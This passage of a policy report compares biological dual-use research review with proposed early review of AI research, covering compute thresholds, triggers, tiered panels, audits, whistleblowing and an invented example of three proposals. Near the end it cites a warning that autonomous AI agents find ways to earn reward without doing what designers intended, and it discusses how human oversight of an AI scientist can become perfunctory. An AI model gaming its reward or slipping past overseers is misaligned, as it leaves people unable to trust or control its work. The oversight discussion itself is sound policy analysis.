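Biological inspectors can look for a freezer, a sealed cabinet or a listed microbe. AI researchers need chips, but often very few. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 training improvements that the developers of two openly released models had adopted. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Eight would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Code is easier to inspect than cells in one respect, because software can read it. Scher suggests that an automated reviewer could screen all of an organisation's research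 code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors need not see trade secrets. This would help with companies that cooperate, but the lack of physical traces makes it harder to review everyone else.

Review is easier when few groups can do the work, as is the case for the most advanced AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. The US select-agent register had 8,599 people on it in 2023, so a government could keep track of that many researchers. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main conferences. The advantage would also shrink if AI systems took over the research, because copying a program is far easier than training a scientist.

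The speed of AI progress makes review harder. The July 2026 life-science policy gives reviewers 90 days. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about half during a 90-day review and more than eightfold during the 441 days that the White House took to replace its 2024 policy.

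It is also harder to say how AI research would cause harm. The scientists who raised alarms about gene splicing and mirror life could describe a specific mechanism that others could check. A plan to train models more cheaply has no such mechanism, because the harm depends on what somebody later trains the model to do. The exception is research on training models in a particular skill, such as programming, that is close to a harmful one.

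AI results spread easily because, as Scher points out, the secret behind a better training method is often a small piece of knowledge, which is hard to protect. That makes review at publication even weaker than it was for the bird flu papers and strengthens the case for acting earlier. A developer can still withdraw a finished model that has stayed on its servers, which nobody could do with an escaped virus. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. Such a late restriction can be blunt, since customers whom the order did not cover also lost access.

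AI developers can measure danger before release by testing the model itself, whereas flu researchers have to use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Developers can also try a method on a small model before a large one. Tests still give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet. Their main value for early review is that they let a reviewer approve a project in stages. A company can train a model part of the way, report what it finds and ask for permission to continue.

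### Treating AI research as dual-use research

Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to classify research on powerful generative models as DURC without prohibiting it. They think the label would have political value because it would show that governments recognise how much these models affect society. They also recommend standard tests for deliberate misuse, independent testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, better training data and hidden watermarks. Nearly all of these measures apply to a model or a dataset, so they would not help much in reviewing a research plan.

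Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, comes closer to early review, arguing that safeguards have to start early in the research because AI is hard to govern. He suggests checklists, research plans filed in advance, and ethics committees, modeled on those in medicine, that consider misuse. These measures require few resources, and Stanford's review of AI grants suggests that a form and a conversation can change a project.

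Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves raise the strongest objection. Biological guidelines called for scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage, and had little lasting effect on how those scientists worked. AI researchers would have even more scenarios to imagine. A checklist is useful if it contains a few questions that the researchers can answer, such as which abilities the work should improve and how anyone would notice if it improved a dangerous one.

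Good intentions should not count for much in the answers. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, argues that focusing on what researchers intended overlooks the harm when others reuse their work. The mousepox team and the designers of the transformer both had harmless aims. But if intentions count for little, somebody has to decide how far a researcher's responsibility extends. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would share it among developers, companies and users, so that researchers are not liable for everything their system might do.

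Sam Weiss Evans would go further and treat all research as potentially dual-use. The earlier objection, that this does not tell reviewers where to look first, applies to AI too. His more useful proposal, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is that funders run oversight as a series of experiments, writing down their assumptions, trying different methods and publishing what worked. One of his examples is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research funder, which set up groups to advise on the legal, ethical and dual-use sides of its programmes. Their advice changed both its calls for proposals and the research. Another is the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, which includes security and ethics experts in its reviews. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2022), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, also base their approach to dual-use research on learning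 and discussion.

This approach may suit AI better than biology. Biological reviewers have learned slowly because they rarely find out whether they were right, but an AI reviewer who predicts that a project will make models better at hacking can check the prediction within months. The approach has two serious difficulties. Evans admits that most researchers have no incentive to take part. Learning from mistakes also works only if people can survive the mistakes, so those who fear mirror life or superintelligence do not want to rely on this approach.

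### Openness and resilience

Other people doubt that anyone should review AI research for danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya set out the main reasons for openness. It spreads the benefits of research and helps scientists build on one another's work, while restrictions could give a few rich companies and countries control over the technology. A restriction may also achieve little if another group will soon make and release the same thing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) also notes that cryptographers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. Because the skills for repairing software can't be separated from those for attacking it, a review that delays a better programming model also delays the repairs it could help make.

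Strict rules risk favouring big companies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that less established teams would struggle to comply, and Meyer and Casagrande heard much the same about small laboratories during the 2014 pause. Exempting small projects would solve this problem but also exempt roughly half the improvements Barnett catalogued.

Whittlestone and Ovadya partly answer the argument about defence. In computer security, researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so the maker has time to fix it. A short delay can therefore help defenders if someone uses it to prepare them. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggest that a trusted outside process could stop companies from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping discoveries to themselves. Reviewing a research plan need not make anything secret, so openness is a much stronger argument against suppressing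 results than against asking what a project might lead to.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put most of the effort into helping society withstand misuse and accidents, rather than into review, because they expect capable models to be widely available whatever regulators do. They consider this resilience the most neglected defence and think many of the AI industry's critics concentrate too heavily on slowing the technology. Their argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Resilience has a major advantage over review because it doesn't require anyone to predict which project will be dangerous. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack regardless of which research made it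 possible.

But society is not very resilient yet. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may stay cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. Even where defenders can win eventually, attackers may have capable AI before most systems are protected.

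Early review could help here by giving defenders notice. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want early warning of AI that automates AI research, and plan to test whether agents can do open-ended research. The agents have failed so far, with expert reviewers rejecting their papers. Such testing resembles early review, although it is meant to inform people rather than stop a project.

### Halting frontier research

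Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose models or makes them much cheaper to train, but would allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

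They argue that the halt has to come early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also think limits on computing alone would fail, because the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Better methods would eventually make ordinary computers powerful enough for dangerous AI, and monitoring those computers would be both difficult and wrong.

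The biologists' tests failed on the transformer because a reviewer could not connect it to any particular harm. Scher and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by treating general ability itself as the danger, so a reviewer need only ask whether the method makes general-purpose models better or much cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. However, their rule also stops nearly all the useful work.

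Whether a halt is worth those sacrifices depends on how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how much a halt would reduce that risk. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk at around 10 per cent. If a halt removed even a tenth of that risk, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today, which would justify very large sacrifices. Critics therefore need to argue that the risk is far lower, or that a halt would not reduce it.

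*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the second argument. It questions whether states would accept enough monitoring, and argues that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware anyway. On this view, steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Scher replies that a ban would discourage most people even if inspectors could not catch everyone. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a ban would cause a long delay but not a permanent halt, since ten years of secret research would achieve what now takes between about five weeks and a year.

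Asilomar is a weak precedent for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, though they cite it as evidence that scientists will agree to restrict their own work. That moratorium lasted about seven months, and the scientists who accepted it expected to resume, whereas the AI halt might last for decades. Mirror life is a closer match, because the proposed ban has no end date and the feared harm is irreversible. But few groups had tried to make a mirror organism, and they could keep most of their research, while AI companies would have to give up their main business. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that a halt would sacrifice benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

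### What should trigger a review?

Supporters of any of these positions except complete openness could use some kind of early review, if only to decide what to watch. They would first have to choose what brings a project to the reviewers' attention.

Two people will usually agree on whether a project meets a trigger based on scale, just as they would with a list of pathogens. But both kinds of trigger can miss important research. Researchers developed about half of the innovations Barnett studied with roughly 10²¹ operations or fewer, and the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is 10,000 times higher. Barnett found that the computing used in such experiments was growing about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ operations by 2028, still a tenth of the EU threshold.

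Review triggers based on expected outcomes can cover small projects, but those used in biology, such as "reasonably anticipated", were too vague. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better method for research at RAND, an American policy institute. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of harm on five-point scales, and the combination places a project in one of four risk categories. The ratings can still be wrong, but other people can see exactly where they disagree with them.

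An AI trigger should also avoid P3CO's circular definition, which left out research meant to discover new threats. A rule that applied only to models that had already failed a danger test would have the same flaw. Using both triggers is probably best, with expected outcomes as the main test and scale as a backstop for projects whose applicants see no danger.

### Tiers, deadlines and expiry dates

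What happens after a project is flagged matters as much as the criteria for flagging it. A broad test did little harm under the Fink report, because a match led only to a conversation, but it can do a lot of harm when a match leads to a ban, as in 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends scaling scrutiny to the risk, both before research begins and throughout it. In AI, this could mean a short form for most projects, a discussion for some, and an outside panel for the few that still look worrying. Reviewing projects in tiers also makes the panel's flags more reliable, as in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals.

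Reviewers need deadlines because delay can become a ban without anyone deciding on one, as it did for the projects suspended in 2025. A deadline is useful only if the rules also cover what happens when reviewers miss it. A low-risk AI project could go ahead, while a high-risk one could continue on a small scale until the panel decides. Scher thinks software could do much of the initial screening, which would make a limit of days realistic for most proposals.

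Restrictions should usually expire unless someone renews them. NIH's 1976 guidelines, which had no revision procedure, outlasted the fear behind them by years. In AI, old rules can become too weak as well as too strict. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁴ at the slower rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the faster one. A computing threshold that nobody updates would soon fail to cover models with the abilities it was written to catch.

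Automatic expiry makes less sense when a single mistake could be irreversible. Supporters of a ban on mirror life or superintelligence can reasonably ask for conditions instead of a date, as Scher and colleagues do. They would lift the halt after, for example, researchers had succeeded for years at making AI systems pursue the intended aims. But a government can keep such a ban forever by never declaring the conditions met.

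### Independence, audits and protected reporting

AI companies have the same conflict of interest that funding agencies had under P3CO, with far more money at stake. Scher points to nuclear power as a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Inspectors inside an AI company could see plans early, without waiting for the company to choose what to send them. They should also be independent of the government in power, unlike the officials who decided NIH's suspensions in 2025.

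Independence and expertise are hard to combine, since the people who best understand frontier research mostly work for the companies doing it. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts reached a sensible decision on gene splicing, which suggests the problem is smaller than it looks. An AI panel could work with a few technical members and several experienced outsiders, provided it can question the researchers.

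An AI scheme should also require a minimum number of audits of projects that nobody flagged. Nobody did such audits for P3CO, and the 2026 policy permits them without requiring any. AI also allows a kind of audit that biology lacks. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that the known research does not explain. If a model became much better at hacking after a year in which the company declared no relevant research, reviewers would have good reason to reread the unflagged proposals. The gain alone would not prove that anyone had hidden something, because developers can't predict abilities well.

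Protected reporting can catch what the audits miss, as a voluntary report did with one planned coronavirus hybrid. For AI, Scher recommends a programme like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such payments suit reports of deliberate violations, but reporting honest mistakes requires something closer to aviation's no-blame system. The 2026 biology policy can penalise honest oversights, which may discourage people from reporting them.

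Reviewers would learn little from all of this without a public record. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends that publishers keep a list of papers they rejected as too risky, and that researchers publish the results they expect before they begin. In biology, these two practices would have shown what reviewers feared and whether it happened, which the existing record seldom does. AI methods age quickly, so sealing the record for a year would meet most of the objection companies will raise, that a public list of promising experiments would help their rivals.

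### Three proposals under such a review

The proposals, rules and numbers in the following example were invented for this report, and no government has adopted such a scheme. Applicants must estimate the chance that success would substantially improve a model's ability to hack, to help make weapons or to do AI research without people. If the chance is at least 10 per cent, or the project would use more than 10²⁴ operations, an outside panel has two weeks to consider it. Other projects are only registered. Approvals expire after six months.

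| Proposal | Operations planned | Scale trigger | Outcome trigger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university team tests a method that might make training three times as efficient | 10²⁰ | No | No | Register and proceed |
| A company uses reinforcement learning to train a model on computer tasks that take people several days | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes, hacking | Proceed in stages, with tests |
| A company builds a system that designs and runs AI experiments | 10²³ | No | Yes, AI research | Small trial first |

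The training method is the hardest to judge, because it would make every ability, harmful or not, cheaper to develop. If applicants had to count such indirect effects, nearly all research on training would go to the panel. A rough calculation suggests that this project doesn't need to. A threefold gain equals about one year of average progress, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher notes. If this one has a 10 per cent chance of working at scale, it would bring future abilities forward by about five weeks on average, or less if another team would have found the method anyway. A claimed hundredfold gain would equal about four years of progress, so the panel should review it regardless of the answers on the form.

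Registration still has a purpose. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, one of them the transformer, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If a new method is of that kind, its importance will become clear only when a company tries it in a large run, which would meet the scale trigger. The panel could then use the register to trace where the method came from. It would not get this second chance with a method that works equally well in small models, so it should expect to miss some of these. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that limits on computing do little to slow such methods.

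The reinforcement learning project is easier to review because the mechanism is clear. A model that can work on a computer for days, test its own programs and recover from errors has most of the skills needed to break into a network. Refusing permission would also stop a very useful product, so it would be better to approve the training in stages. Suppose a test attack has ten independent steps, and the company predicts that the finished model will manage each with 80 per cent probability, which gives it about an 11 per cent chance of completing the whole attack. If a test halfway through training finds 90 per cent on each step, or about 35 per cent for the whole attack, the company would have to stop and return to the panel, well before anyone could use the model. The panel could then require better security, limit who may use the model, or give software makers early access so they can repair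 flaws first.

Conditions are preferable to a ban here mainly because a false alarm would only make this company wait two weeks and do some testing. The tuberculosis researchers lost much more than that in 2025.

The third proposal needs the most care because the system could carry out thousands of projects like the first two. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe an "AI scientist" as an agent that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and carries them out with little human supervision. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the results, and much of AI research fits that description. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the system's chance of success, though the 10 per cent threshold is low. The papers that Kapoor and colleagues' experts rejected suggest a low chance, while Anthropic's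 estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026 suggests a higher one.

The system should have to submit each of its experiments to the same questions that people answer, because those experiments would escape review if the panel approved the system only once. *Hephaestus* (2026), a design for an automated cybersecurity researcher, proposes something similar, with dual-use limits that the system takes into account while planning. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests tests before use, restricted abilities and audit logs for agents with access to sensitive tools. A separate program should apply the limits, because Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are good at finding ways to earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted.

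A person would have to approve the riskiest experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this too, but warns that human review may become perfunctory. If the system proposed 1,000 experiments a day and the filter flagged 5 per cent of them, a reviewer would have 50 to read. At ten minutes each, that would take more than eight hours, and by the afternoon most people would be approving experiments without reading them properly. The panel should base the size of the trial on how many flagged experiments its staff can read properly. With two reviewers who each read 12 a day, the limit would be about 480 proposed experiments a day. The company could raise this limit by hiring more reviewers or by showing, on a sample that outsiders have checked, that the filter can flag fewer experiments without missing dangerous ones. Any change that the system makes to its own code would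 need a new application, because the panel would not have examined the changed system.
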